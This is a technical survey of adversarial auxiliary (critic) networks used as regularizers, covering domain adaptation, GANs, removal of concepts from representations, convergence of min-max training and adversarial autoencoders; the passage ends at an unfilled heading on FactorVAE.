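# Adversarial auxiliary networks as regularizers in interpretability and alignment training

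## How a critic network shapes another network

An adversarial auxiliary network is a second neural network trained alongside a main one. Its success or failure serves as a penalty or reward in the main network's training. Researchers use such networks to make artificial images resemble real ones, to remove information about a writer's sex or dialect from the features a classifier uses, to make several predictors differ from one another, and to train language models together with the models that judge them. Researchers call the second network an adversary, a discriminator or a judge, and "critic" here covers all three. It does not refer to the critic in reinforcement learning, which estimates future reward. The main network may be called an encoder, a generator, a policy or a prover.

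A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, that are set during training. Between input and output, the network turns each example into a vector, or list of numbers, called the example's representation. A network that classifies film reviews as favourable or unfavourable might turn each review into three hundred numbers, from which a small final layer computes the classification. The training objective, or loss, measures how badly the network performs, and gradient descent lowers it by repeatedly making small changes to every parameter.

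The task alone rarely determines the representation, because many representations support equally good verdicts, and some of them also encode the reviewer's age. A regularizer is a term that designers add to the objective to favour some of these solutions over others. The familiar kind has a fixed formula, such as a penalty on the size of the parameters. A critic replaces the formula with something that changes as the main network changes, which makes it appealing but also causes two characteristic failures. Training the two networks may never converge, or the main network may learn to score well with the critic without having the property that the designer wanted the critic to measure, which is known as gaming the critic.

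### The general objective

In most of these systems the main network minimises

task loss + λ × critic term

where λ is a number the designer picks. At λ = 0 this is ordinary training, and as λ grows the task counts for less. What distinguishes the template is that the critic term is itself the outcome of an optimisation. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, spelled this out for classifiers that must carry over from a labelled "source" collection to an unlabelled "target" one, for example from reviews of books to reviews of kitchen appliances. Their critic reads a representation and estimates which collection the example came from. The regularizer is

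R = the maximum, over all settings of the critic's parameters, of (− the critic's loss)

so R is large when the best available critic can tell the collections apart. The main network's updates lower R, while the critic's updates raise the quantity inside the maximum. The solution they look for is a saddle point, where the main network is at a minimum given the critic and the critic is at its maximum given the main network. This is an equilibrium: neither network can improve its own objective by changing alone. Gradient reversal, which flips the sign of the critic's gradient on its way into the main network, is one way of running both updates in a single pass.

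In work on robustness, "adversarial training" usually means training on perturbed inputs. A search finds a small change to an image that makes the network misclassify it, and the network then trains on the changed image with the right label. The search has no learned parameters and changes the network's inputs, whereas a critic is trained and takes what the main network produces as its input. The two can be combined, and *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness* (2019) uses a trained critic in a regularizer designed to improve robustness.

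A fixed penalty can serve a similar purpose without a second network, for example by penalising the distance between the average source representation and the average target representation. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, described that method as a "first-order" approximation to their own. A fixed penalty avoids the need to keep two networks' training in balance, and its designer knows exactly which difference it measures. However, it misses every other difference, while a critic can in principle detect any difference that is present.

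### Origins

Jürgen Schmidhuber built the first games of this kind between neural networks in 1990. In his "artificial curiosity", one network generated actions, a second predicted their consequences, and the first network's reward was the second's prediction error. Predictability minimization followed in 1991. *Learning Factorial Codes by Predictability Minimization* (Schmidhuber, 1992) describes it as "two opposing forces". A predictor guesses each unit of a representation from the others, while the units learn to be unpredictable.

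The idea became widespread in June 2014 with *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014), which introduced generative adversarial networks, or GANs. A generator turns random noise into an image, and a critic estimates the probability that an image came from the real data. A few months later, Ganin and Lempitsky applied the same kind of adversarial training to a classifier's internal representation and introduced gradient reversal. They noted that their measure of the gap between two distributions was very similar to the one in GANs.

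Priority is disputed. Schmidhuber (2020), in *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity (1990)*, argues that a GAN is the 1990 system with an environment that returns only whether an output belongs to the training set. He also objects to the GAN paper's remark that predictability minimization "is only a regularizer" attached to some other task. His evidence on this narrower point is good, because his 1996 paper states that the units maximise essentially the objective that the predictors minimise, and the experiments he cites had no other task. Still, the remark reflects a real difference in use, since the same two-network game can be the whole objective, as in a GAN, or one term among several.

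### What it means to shape geometry

A representation with three hundred numbers is a point in three-hundred-dimensional space, and a group of examples is a cloud of such points. A critic that predicts a concept from the representation uses differences in where the clouds lie, so the main network can raise the critic's loss only by moving the points.

The mildest such change moves the class means until they coincide. This is enough to defeat a linear critic, which can only take weighted sums of the coordinates. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if every class has the same mean. For the usual convex losses, a linear classifier's average loss on a class is at least its loss at the class mean. If all the means coincide, the classifier gives the same output at each of them, so it can do no better than a constant guess. Equivalently, every coordinate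 has zero covariance with the concept, so no direction in the space rises or falls on average as the concept changes. Training can also decorrelate the coordinates from one another, when the critic predicts one coordinate from the others.

A more flexible critic can detect differences in shape and spread as well as position, so the two clouds of activations must overlap throughout to fool it. Ganin and colleagues show this on a toy problem. Their source data were two interleaved crescents of 150 points each, one per class, and their target data were a similar set without labels, rotated by 35 degrees. They trained a network with 15 hidden units twice. A critic was trained alongside it both times, but its gradient reached the hidden layer in only one run. Without that gradient, some target points formed clusters containing no source points, and the classifier made errors on the target data.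 With it, target points were spread evenly among source points, and the classifier labeled both sets perfectly. Many hidden units in the run without the gradient roughly captured the angle of rotation, and the two main groups of these units were absent in the run with it.

### What an ideal critic measures

If no function could do better than the critic, the critic's loss equals a known quantity, and the main network is in effect minimising that quantity.

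Take the GAN first. Let p(x) be the density of real data at a point x and q(x) the density of the generator's output there. The critic outputs D(x), its estimated probability that x is real, and its training maximises the average of log D(x) over real examples plus the average of log(1 − D(x)) over generated ones. A single point x contributes

p(x) log D(x) + q(x) log(1 − D(x))

and setting the derivative with respect to D(x) to zero gives

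D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

Where real examples are three times as dense as generated ones, the best output is 0.75, and where the densities match it is 0.5. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026), a recent textbook, accordingly treats the ideal critic as a local density ratio. Goodfellow and colleagues then put this output back into the objective and obtained

−log 4 + 2 × JS(p, q).

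JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is the average of the Kullback–Leibler divergences of p and q from their midpoint distribution m = (p + q)/2, where the divergence of p from m is the average under p of log(p/m). It is zero only when p and q are identical, and its square root is a true distance (*Some Theoretical Properties of GANs*, 2018). So against an ideal critic, the generator's only optimum is an exact copy of the data distribution. The derivation assumes that the generator can pick any density and that the critic reaches its optimum at every step. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that real networks lack such guarantees.

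Concept removal works in the same way with different quantities. Let Z be the concept and h the representation. For each h the critic outputs a probability for every value of Z, and its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true value, the cross-entropy. On average this loss splits into two parts:

critic's loss = H(Z|h) + average divergence of the critic's output from the true probabilities of Z given h.

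The second part is never negative, and it vanishes when the critic outputs the true probabilities. The lowest attainable loss is therefore H(Z|h), the conditional entropy, which is the uncertainty about Z that remains once h is known. Mutual information is the drop in uncertainty that h brings about:

I(h;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|h).

H(Z) depends only on the data, so the main network cannot change it, and any rise in the ideal critic's loss is an equal fall in the mutual information. *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training* (Moyer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) gives this derivation for the adversarial method. The GAN result is a special case in which Z records whether an example is real or generated. If the two kinds are equally common, I(x;Z) equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

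A small case gives a sense of scale. Let Z be a balanced yes-or-no concept, so that H(Z) is one bit, and let h be a single bit that agrees with Z 90% of the time. The ideal critic gives probability 0.9 to the value that h indicates, and its average loss is

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 bit.

At 90% agreement, the representation carries 1 − 0.469, or about 0.53 bit. This falls to 0.19 bit at 75% agreement, about 0.01 at 56%, and zero at 50%. At 10% agreement it is 0.53 bit again, because a bit that is nearly always wrong can be flipped to give the right answer. A main network can therefore maximise a particular critic's loss by reversing the signal, without removing any information. For this reason, *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations* (2019) changes the main network's term to reward uncertainty in the critic's output instead of error. *Learning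 Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training* (2025) also uses a term that pulls the critic's output towards the uniform distribution.

Low mutual information limits every attacker at once. *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation* (2019) proves that a high H(Z|h) guarantees a minimum error rate for any attacker with no other source of information about the concept. When the concept correlates with the task, a representation that determines the task label must carry at least as much information about the concept as the label does. *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (2020) derives limits of this kind, which no choice of λ can avoid.

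### Critics from a limited class

Real critics are networks of some particular size and design. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, adapt the definitions to this fact. They replace the minimum over all possible critics with a minimum over a stated class V, and call the resulting drop in uncertainty V-information. A smaller class can never reach a lower loss than a larger one that contains it. As long as V includes every constant guess, the starting uncertainty H(Z) stays the same, and so

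H(Z) − (lowest loss in V) ≤ I(h;Z).

A limited critic gives a lower bound on the information. The same holds for GANs, where any choice of critic function gives a lower bound on the divergence between the two distributions, according to lecture notes from the University of Washington.

A critic gives only a lower bound on the information a representation carries about a concept Z, so driving that bound to zero does not show that the concept has been removed. For example, suppose a representation has two bits, where the first is a fair coin flip r and the second equals r when Z is 0 and the opposite of r when Z is 1. Neither bit alone carries any information about Z. Both classes have their mean at (0.5, 0.5), so every linear critic does no better than guessing. But any model that can compare the two bits recovers Z every time, so the representation carries the full bit of information about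 Z. Xu and colleagues make the same point with encryption. An encrypted message contains everything the plain text does, but almost none of it is usable without decryption. Similarly, later layers of the main network may be able to recover a concept that the critic cannot detect.

They also tested how far protection extends beyond the critic used in training. They trained representations against one family of neural networks on three datasets common in fairness research, then attacked those representations with other families. The representations generally held against the family used in training and failed against the others.

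Moyer and colleagues train without a critic. They derive an upper bound on I(h;Z), the mutual information between the representation and the concept to be removed, from how much the representation varies from input to input and how well a decoder that receives the concept separately can rebuild the input. All the networks minimise the same objective. On census records, with gender as the concept to remove, a classifier trained to predict gender from their representation reached 77.6% accuracy, compared with 88.8% for an earlier adversarial method. Always guessing the majority gender gives 67.5%. Their method also had slightly higher task accuracy. However, the networks were small, the data was tabular, and training used an estimate of the bound based on pairwise comparisons, so the results support dropping the critic less strongly than the theory does.

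A concept is guarded against a class of classifiers when no classifier in that class can predict it from the representation better than a constant guess. Leakage is the concept information that some classifier can still recover after an attempt to remove it. Any claim of success should specify the class, because the two-bit representation above is guarded against linear classifiers, yet a small nonlinear classifier can recover the concept completely.

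The critic used in training may be less accurate than the best classifier in its own class. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained a network to judge the sentiment of tweets while a critic predicted the writer's race, with the two groups balanced so that chance was 50%. After 50 passes through the data, the critic's accuracy was 49.0%. They then trained an attacker, a new classifier, on the finished representation, and it reached 56.0%. The attacker had the same architecture and training data as the critic, so its higher accuracy shows that the critic had not reached the best accuracy possible for its class.

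## Getting the two networks to converge

Training a single network usually converges because each sufficiently small gradient step lowers the loss. The loss has a lower bound, so the gradients must eventually shrink towards zero. The parameters also cannot return to an earlier setting, because the loss there was higher.

When a main network is trained against a critic, its steps lower the shared objective and the critic's steps raise it, so after many steps both networks can be back where they began. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) illustrates this with long sequences of moves, each of which improves the result for the player making it. If both players minimise the same function, its value falls throughout the sequence and so measures their progress. But if one of them maximises it, the same values recur and the sequence can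 return to its starting point.

### The Dirac-GAN

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, reduced the problem to two numbers. The real data is a single point at 0, the generator always outputs a single point θ, and the critic gives each point x the score ψx. The name refers to the Dirac distribution, which puts all its probability on one point. A high score here means "generated", so the critic's updates raise the score at θ and the generator's updates lower it. Up to a constant, the shared objective is

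L(θ, ψ) = f(θψ), where f(t) = −log(1 + e^(−t)).

This f is the logistic loss of the original GAN. The only equilibrium is θ = ψ = 0, where the generator matches the data and the critic gives every point the same score.

With very small steps, the two parameters follow their gradients:

rate of change of θ = −ψ f′(θψ)

rate of change of ψ = θ f′(θψ)

The first line times θ plus the second line times ψ equals zero. This sum is half the rate of change of θ² + ψ², so θ² + ψ² stays constant and the pair moves around a circle without getting closer to the centre. If θ starts at 1 and ψ at 0, the critic's slope grows and moves the generated point towards 0. The slope is steepest when the point reaches 0, so the point passes through to the other side. The point turns back only after the slope has fallen and changed sign.

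The same result follows from the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the two rates. At the equilibrium its rows are (0, −f′(0)) and (f′(0), 0), and its eigenvalues are ±f′(0)i. The real part of an eigenvalue determines how fast a small error grows or shrinks, and the imaginary part determines how fast it rotates. Both real parts are zero here, so the error rotates without growing or shrinking. For the logistic loss, f′(0) = 1/2.

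Real training takes steps of finite size, and these make matters worse. Suppose both networks update simultaneously from (1, 0) with step size 0.2. The generator's gradient is zero because ψ = 0, while the critic moves by 0.2 × 1/2 × 1 = 0.1, so the pair goes to (1, 0.1). The next step leads to about (0.990, 0.195). The squared distance from the equilibrium has risen from 1 to 1.010 and then to 1.019, because each step follows the tangent of the circle and lands outside it. Near the equilibrium, a step of size h multiplies the distance by

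√(1 + h² f′(0)²),

or about 1.005 in this case. A full turn takes about 63 steps and widens the spiral by 37%. A smaller step slows this growth, but Mescheder and colleagues prove that the distance increases for every positive step size. When they updated the two networks in alternation instead, the pair went round in stable cycles and showed no sign of converging.

### Penalising the critic's slope

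When the generator sits exactly on the data, at θ = 0, the objective is f(0) whatever the critic's slope is. The critic therefore has no reason to flatten out, and any slope it still has moves the generator away again. A zero-centred gradient penalty supplies the missing reason. It subtracts from the critic's objective

(γ/2) × the average squared gradient of the critic's output with respect to its input,

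where γ is the penalty weight. For the critic ψx that gradient is ψ, so the penalty is (γ/2)ψ², and the critic's rate of change gains the term −γψ. The eigenvalues become

−γ/2 ± √(γ²/4 − f′(0)²).

With γ = 0.5 these are −0.25 ± 0.433i. A simultaneous step of size 0.2 has eigenvalues 0.95 ± 0.087i, whose absolute value is about 0.954. Near the equilibrium, the error now shrinks by about 5% per step on average and halves every 15 steps. It shrinks unevenly, and the first step from (1, 0) still leads to (1, 0.1) because the penalty has no effect on a slope of zero.

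The weight matters as well as its sign. For the same step size of 0.2, the formula gives these long-run factors:

| Penalty weight γ | Factor per step | Behaviour near the equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.005 | spirals outwards |
| 0.05 | 1.000 | neither grows nor shrinks |
| 0.5 | 0.954 | spirals inwards |
| 1 | 0.900 | shrinks without rotating |
| 5 | 0.990 | shrinks slowly |
| 11 | 1.195 | overshoots and diverges |

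A weak penalty needs a small learning rate, because in the rotating cases the error shrinks only if the learning rate is below γ/f′(0)², which is 4γ for the logistic loss. A strong penalty keeps the critic so flat that the generator gets little signal, and a very strong one makes the critic's own updates overshoot.

### Which methods converge locally

A method converges locally if training reaches the equilibrium from every starting point close enough to it, given small enough learning rates. Mescheder and colleagues compared the common methods by this standard. They distinguished data that spreads through the whole input space, with a probability density wherever it occurs, from data that may lie on a lower-dimensional surface within that space.

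| Method | Change to the original GAN | Spread-out data | Data on a thin surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unregularized GAN | none | yes | no |
| WGAN | unbounded scores, with a cap on the critic's slope | no | no |
| WGAN-GP | penalty for slopes that differ from a positive target | no | no |
| DRAGAN | another penalty with a non-zero target | yes | no |
| Instance noise | random noise added to real and generated examples | yes | yes |
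| Consensus optimisation | penalty on the size of both networks' gradients | yes | yes |
| Zero-centred penalty | slope penalty on real data, generated data or both | yes | yes |

The last column matters more in practice. A photograph with a million pixels is a point in a million-dimensional space, but almost every point there looks like static, and natural images probably lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions. When the data lies exactly on such a surface, the critic can have a slope pointing off it without any effect on its scores for real images. A generator that has reached the surface then follows that slope away from it. The Dirac-GAN is the extreme case, where the surface is a single point. Data spread narrowly around a surface is only slightly better, because the eigenvalues then lie so close to the imaginary axis that convergence can require impractically small learning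 rates.

The Wasserstein GAN (WGAN) fails for a different reason. Its critic estimates how far probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, and training converges if the critic reaches its optimum before every generator update. In the Dirac-GAN, however, the critic's optimal slope jumps from −1 to 1 as θ passes through 0, and a fixed number of critic updates is not enough to reach the new optimum. WGAN-GP replaces the cap on the slope with a penalty that pushes the slope toward a nonzero value, so the critic keeps moving the generator even after the generator has matched the data.

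Instance noise blurs both distributions until they overlap, so the critic loses accuracy if it keeps a steep slope. The zero-centred penalty began as an approximation to this noise that does not require sampling. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, still lists noise and zero-centred penalties as the two ways to ensure local convergence.

Mescheder and colleagues then proved local convergence for general GANs with a penalty on either real data (R1) or generated data (R2). Their theorem assumes the generator can reproduce the data exactly and the critic is strong enough to detect any departure from that solution. The first assumption is hard to meet outside image generation. In concept removal, it would require the main network to do its task while leaving the critic nothing to detect, which is impossible when the task label correlates with the concept.

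A failure in this table also does not rule out good results. Mescheder and colleagues prove that WGAN-GP does not converge on the Dirac-GAN, but in the same paper it performed well on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They suggest that it may circle the equilibrium closely enough to produce good images, or may settle at a different kind of equilibrium that the two-parameter Dirac-GAN does not have.

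### Far from the equilibrium

Local theorems do not cover the start of training, when the generator's output looks nothing like the data. In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on StackedMNIST, where each image combines three handwritten digits and all 1,000 combinations are equally common. With R1 alone, training diverged early, even though a local theorem covers this case, and changing the penalty weight between 0.1 and 100 did not help. With R1 and R2 together, training was stable.

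Their explanation is that a penalty on real data has little effect on the critic's slope away from that data. Generated samples are far from the real data early in training, and the critic's gradient on them exploded in every run that diverged. The result comes from one small architecture and was reported without error bars. Mescheder and colleagues had already trained a GAN on all 1,000 ImageNet classes with R1 alone, so R1 is sometimes enough, but the second penalty is a sensible default for a new system.

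Stable training did not ensure varied output. With both penalties, a generator trained with the original GAN loss produced only 693 of the 1,000 combinations. This is mode dropping, in which the generator leaves out whole groups of the data. Mode collapse strictly means that the output has little variety, in the worst case a single image, though many papers use the two terms interchangeably.

Huang and colleagues trace the problem to the way the original loss treats real and generated examples separately. If one boundary separates all the real examples from all the generated ones, the generator can improve its loss by moving every sample just across that boundary, even if all of them cross at the same place. A relativistic loss compares the examples in pairs instead:

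f(critic's score for a generated example − critic's score for a real example).

Under the relativistic loss, each generated example has to do well against real examples from every part of the data. Sun and colleagues had shown that the original loss has exponentially many poor local minima, while the relativistic loss has none that correspond to dropped modes. With the relativistic loss and both penalties, the StackedMNIST generator produced all 1,000 combinations, and its divergence from the uniform distribution fell from 0.927 to 0.078.

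Training with the relativistic loss still needs the penalties. In the Dirac-GAN, the real point's score is always zero, so the relativistic objective is again f(θψ) and the parameters circle the equilibrium as before. Even when a loss surface has no bad minima, opposed gradient updates to the two networks may not reach the good ones.

The full system, R3GAN, combined this loss with a newer image architecture and did not need most of the ad hoc techniques in StyleGAN2, a widely used earlier GAN. On a standard set of face images, it reached a Fréchet inception distance (lower means closer to real images) of 2.75, against 3.78 for StyleGAN2. Much of that gain came from the architecture, since the distance fell only from 12.46 to 11.65 when Huang and colleagues changed just the loss in a stripped-down StyleGAN2. *GAS* (2025) has since used the same recipe to train a faster sampler for diffusion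 models, and *RAF* (2026) applies both penalties in speech synthesis, together with two losses that compare generated and real audio directly.

### Whether an equilibrium exists, and whether training can find it

Some games have no equilibrium to converge to. Daskalakis and colleagues give the example of (x − y)², where one player chooses x to minimise it, the other chooses y to maximise it, and both x and y lie between 0 and 1. The best x for any y is x = y, but moving y to the farther end of the interval then raises the objective, so no pair is stable.

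If x has to commit first, however, the game has a solution at x = 0.5, which limits the maximum over y to 0.25. This is still not an equilibrium, because once y has moved to 1, x could lower the objective by moving toward it. The regularizer R defined earlier is a maximum over all critics, so it describes a sequential game like this one. Gradient training instead updates each network against the other's current state, so the networks can keep changing even when the sequential game has a solution.

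*GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* (2020) shows that the problem affects GANs too, some of which have no equilibrium even locally. It proposes a weaker notion, the proximal equilibrium, in which the critic can partly adjust to a change in the generator before the change is evaluated. A parameter controls how far the critic can adjust, with the ordinary equilibrium at one extreme and the sequential solution at the other. *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap* (2021) notes that most studies of GAN equilibria assume networks of unlimited capacity, which real systems do not have.

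Even when an equilibrium exists, it can be hard to find. If the objective is convex for the minimiser and concave for the maximiser, standard methods find a solution efficiently. Some erasure problems with linear critics have a relaxation of this form, but problems with neural networks do not. For general objectives, Daskalakis and colleagues prove that even deciding whether an approximate equilibrium exists is NP-hard. They therefore turn to approximate local equilibria, where neither side can gain more than a small amount by a small move. These always exist if the moves are small enough, but finding one is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, and an efficient algorithm for any PPAD-complete problem would also compute Nash equilibria of general games efficiently.

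An algorithm that can only query the objective's value and gradient can need a number of queries exponential in the dimension to find an approximate local equilibrium. In ordinary minimisation, gradient descent finds an approximate local minimum in a number of queries proportional to L/ε, where ε is the allowed error and L measures how quickly the gradient can change.

The 2020 proof relied on constraints that tied the two players' choices together. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) extended the hardness to very simple bilinear objectives but relied on the same kind of constraints. A main network and its critic normally have separate parameters that can vary independently, so these results might not have applied to them. In *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026) proved that the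 problem remains PPAD-hard when each player's choices range freely over a box. They also concluded that descent against ascent has no potential function, meaning no single quantity that improves at every step as the loss does in ordinary training. This is consistent with the cycling that practitioners report.

These are worst-case results. The proofs construct objectives that encode a hard computational problem, and nothing suggests that a typical GAN's objective does the same. But the results do rule out an efficient training method that works for every pair of networks, unless every problem in PPAD can be solved efficiently. Evidence of convergence therefore has to come from the particular system being trained.

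Training can converge to a result the designer did not want. A critic that gives every input the same score is in equilibrium with any main network, and the theorem of Mescheder and colleagues has to exclude this case by assumption. Training against a linear critic can settle once the class means coincide, even if a nonlinear classifier could still recover the class. Consensus optimisation, a stabilising method that penalises large gradients in both networks, can also create new resting points that are not equilibria of the original game.

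### Choosing the settings

Becker, Pandit and colleagues (2023), in *Local Convergence of Gradient Descent-Ascent for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, worked out how the main settings interact for a critic built from smooth bumps of width σ. Their generator is a set of points that move freely, and they study what happens once some of these points are close to a real one. Let r be the weight of a penalty on the critic's overall size. Training is locally stable if

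critic's learning rate < 2/r, and generator's learning rate < rσ²,

provided that the generated points near each real point carry less total probability than it does. A critic with finer detail therefore needs a slower generator, and halving the width of the bumps cuts the generator's limit to a quarter. With one real point, one generated point of equal weight and equal learning rates, their eigenvalues have the same form as those of the penalised Dirac-GAN, with 1/σ in place of f′(0). The analysis is exact for this model, but a deep critic changes its own features during training, so the inequalities are better as a guide to direction than as numbers to copy.

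**Update ratio.** Extra critic updates do not stop the two networks from circling. In the Dirac-GAN, alternating training fails to converge for any fixed number of critic updates per generator update, and Mescheder and colleagues found that giving the two networks different learning rates did not help either. With a zero-centred penalty, one critic update per generator update gave stable training on CIFAR-10, so that ratio is a reasonable starting point. Extra updates are still useful for bringing the critic closer to the best in its class, which makes its loss a better measure of what the main network still reveals.

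Huang and colleagues started with a learning rate of 0.0002 and lowered it to 0.00005 in all but the StackedMNIST run. They used the Adam optimiser without momentum, the running average of past gradients that normally speeds up training, because momentum can worsen a GAN's dynamics. Adam also averages squared gradients to scale its steps. They kept this average short, with a decay setting that rose from 0.9 to 0.99, and found that the common value of 0.999 made their ImageNet models unstable.

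No penalty weight carries over between problems. The final weights in R3GAN ranged from 0.005 on CIFAR-10 to 15 on large face images, so a new system needs a search over several orders of magnitude. The penalty also has to be applied at every step. Applying it only once every eight batches, a common way to save computation, slightly reduced image quality on real photographs and caused complete failure on StackedMNIST and several two-dimensional test problems.

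**Warm-up.** R3GAN's penalty weight starts at ten times its final value, because a strong penalty smooths both distributions while they are still far apart. The weight then falls over the first 8% to 20% of training. In runs where the learning rate also changes, it falls over the same period. *Temporal Difference Flows* (2025), which trains a generator conditioned on states and actions rather than an image model, also reduces the weight tenfold, from 0.05 to 0.005, but over the whole run.

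Many systems also keep a running average of the generator's parameters and use that average as the final model. In the Dirac-GAN, the average over a full cycle lies exactly at the equilibrium, even though training never reaches it. Averaging can therefore produce a good model from a run that is still circling, so a good averaged model is not evidence that the networks have converged.

### Signs of trouble

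When training oscillates, the losses rise and fall in a repeating pattern, or the main network's outputs keep returning to earlier states. This is not always a problem. In the model of Becker and colleagues, most of the fastest-converging settings oscillate as they converge, so it helps to check whether the swings get smaller. Measurements on held-out data at several checkpoints are more informative than the losses, although Mescheder and colleagues caution that no known metric reliably detects non-convergence in high dimensions. If the swings persist, results from the Dirac-GAN suggest that a smaller learning rate or a stronger penalty may help.

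Saturation occurs when the critic becomes so confident that the main network's gradient almost vanishes. With the logistic loss, that gradient is proportional to 1/(1 + e^t), where t is how strongly the critic scores a generated example as fake. The factor is 0.5 when the critic is undecided and 0.007 at a score of 5, so the main network learns least when its samples are worst. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a non-saturating loss, which changes the factor to 1/(1 + e^(−t)), or 0.993 at the same score. This keeps the gradient large early in training but does not stop the circling. On the Dirac-GAN, simultaneous updates still fail to converge at any learning rate.

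The opposite warning sign is a critic whose gradient on generated samples grows without limit, as in the StackedMNIST runs that diverged. Logging the average squared gradient separately for real and generated examples helps catch this early. In Huang and colleagues' stable runs, the two averages were roughly equal almost from the start. A growing gap between them can also mean the critic has begun to memorise its training data.

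Mode collapse may not show up in the loss curves, since the run that produced 693 of 1,000 combinations was stable. Detecting it requires measuring variety directly, such as by running a separate classifier on the generated images and counting the categories that appear.

Critic accuracy that stays at chance is the hardest sign to interpret. The main network may have removed everything the critic could use, or the critic may have stopped learning, perhaps because its penalty is too heavy or its learning rate too low. The simplest check is to freeze the main network and keep training the critic. If the critic's accuracy rises, the two networks had not reached an equilibrium.

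## Matching a prior or making the parts of a code independent

An autoencoder is a pair of networks that learn to compress data. The encoder turns an input, such as a photograph, into a short vector called a latent code, and the decoder reconstructs the input from that code. Training only penalizes reconstruction error, so the encoder can arrange the codes in almost any way that still lets the decoder reconstruct the inputs. One number in the code may mix an object's position with its size, and a code picked at random may decode to nonsense.

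A critic can compare the codes with a distribution the designer chose, so that random draws from that distribution decode to realistic images. It can also test for dependence between the numbers in a code, called its units. A code is factorial if its units are statistically independent, and many researchers hoped that each unit of such a code would describe one property of the input.

### Predictability minimization

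In predictability minimization, each code unit has a predictor that estimates it from all the other units. Both sides share one objective,

the sum over units i of the average of (yᵢ − predicted yᵢ)²,

which the predictors minimise and the encoder maximises. Each yᵢ lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose a code has two binary units that are each 1 for half of the inputs and agree 90% of the time. The best prediction of the second unit is 0.9 when the first is 1 and 0.1 when the first is 0, which gives a mean squared error of 0.09. If the units were independent, the best prediction would always be 0.5 and the error would be 0.25. Because the encoder is trained to increase this error, training pushes it to make the units independent.

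Against an ideal predictor, the error for any unit is

variance of yᵢ − variance of the best prediction of yᵢ.

The encoder can raise the prediction error by making the unit vary more or by making the best prediction constant. A unit that never changes has an error of zero, so training pushes the encoder to keep every unit informative. A unit's variance is largest when its values lie at the ends of its range, which is why the units tend to become binary. The proof that the method favours factorial codes covers only binary ones, as Schmidhuber acknowledges. When his group applied simple versions to images in the 1990s, the units became detectors for features such as bars at particular orientations, which neuroscientists already knew from animal vision.

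When units are not binary, the predictors can miss some dependence between them, because minimizing squared error only trains them to estimate a unit's average given the others. Suppose a two-unit code takes the values (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) equally often. The second unit averages zero whatever the first unit is, so no predictor does better than always guessing zero. The units are still dependent, since the second is always 0 when the first is 1.

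*Adversarial Dependence Minimization* (De Plaen, Tuytelaars and colleagues, 2025) closes this gap by giving the critic a second set of networks, which transform each unit before the predictors estimate it. In the four-point example, squaring both units is enough to reveal their dependence, because the squares always add up to 1. The method rescales every transformed unit to mean 0 and variance 1, since otherwise the critic could reach zero error by making them all constant. With networks of unlimited capacity, the encoder does best by making the units fully independent, which gives an average error of exactly 1.

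In a test on small photographs, the error approached 1, and a separate measure of dependence, taken on held-out images, fell well below the level reached with a penalty on linear correlation. De Plaen and colleagues also trained a classifier to recognise only the shape of objects in synthetic scenes, then checked what else its representation contained. Adding the critic raised a nearest-neighbour classifier's accuracy from 16.4% to 98.9% on colour and from 25.0% to 81.8% on texture, but accuracy on the number of objects stayed at 36%.

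The method did less well when trained on ImageNet photographs without labels. A linear classifier reached 65.3% on its features, compared with 73.2% for Barlow Twins, which penalises only linear correlation. De Plaen and colleagues suggest that removing all redundancy may leave information in a form that only a nonlinear classifier can extract. They also note that the method may spread one concept over several units, for example by storing a number from 1 to 16 as four independent bits. Neither outcome would help someone trying to read one concept from each unit.

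### Adversarial autoencoders

Makhzani, Goodfellow and colleagues (2015), in *Adversarial Autoencoders*, used a GAN critic on the code instead of the image. The designer first picks a prior, meaning the distribution that the codes should follow. Training on each batch then has three steps:

1. The encoder and decoder lower the reconstruction error.
2. The critic learns to distinguish samples of the prior from codes that the encoder produced.
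3. The encoder changes its codes so that the critic mistakes them for samples of the prior.

The last two steps use the GAN objective, with prior samples as the real examples and codes as the generated ones. With an ideal critic, the encoder therefore does best when the distribution of its codes exactly matches the prior.

The main alternative is the variational autoencoder, or VAE. Its encoder outputs a mean and a variance for each unit and draws the code at random from the resulting distribution. A fixed penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, keeps each input's distribution close to the prior. Computing this penalty requires a formula for the prior, whereas a critic needs only samples from it. This let Makhzani and colleagues arrange codes for handwritten digits along a spiral sheet. When the prior was ten separate Gaussian clusters, their codes matched the clusters, while a VAE's codes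 differed from them systematically.

They also gave the critic the digit labels for 10,000 of the 50,000 training images, so that each cluster corresponded to one digit. Position within a cluster then reflected handwriting style, with upright digits in one region and slanted digits in another. This arrangement was the same for all the digits they displayed.

As a generator, the system had an estimated log-likelihood of 340 on held-out digits, compared with 225 for the original GAN, when the estimates used 10,000 generated samples. With 10 million samples, the scores were 427 and 386, so the smaller sample accounted for much of the original gap.

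### FactorVAE and total correlation

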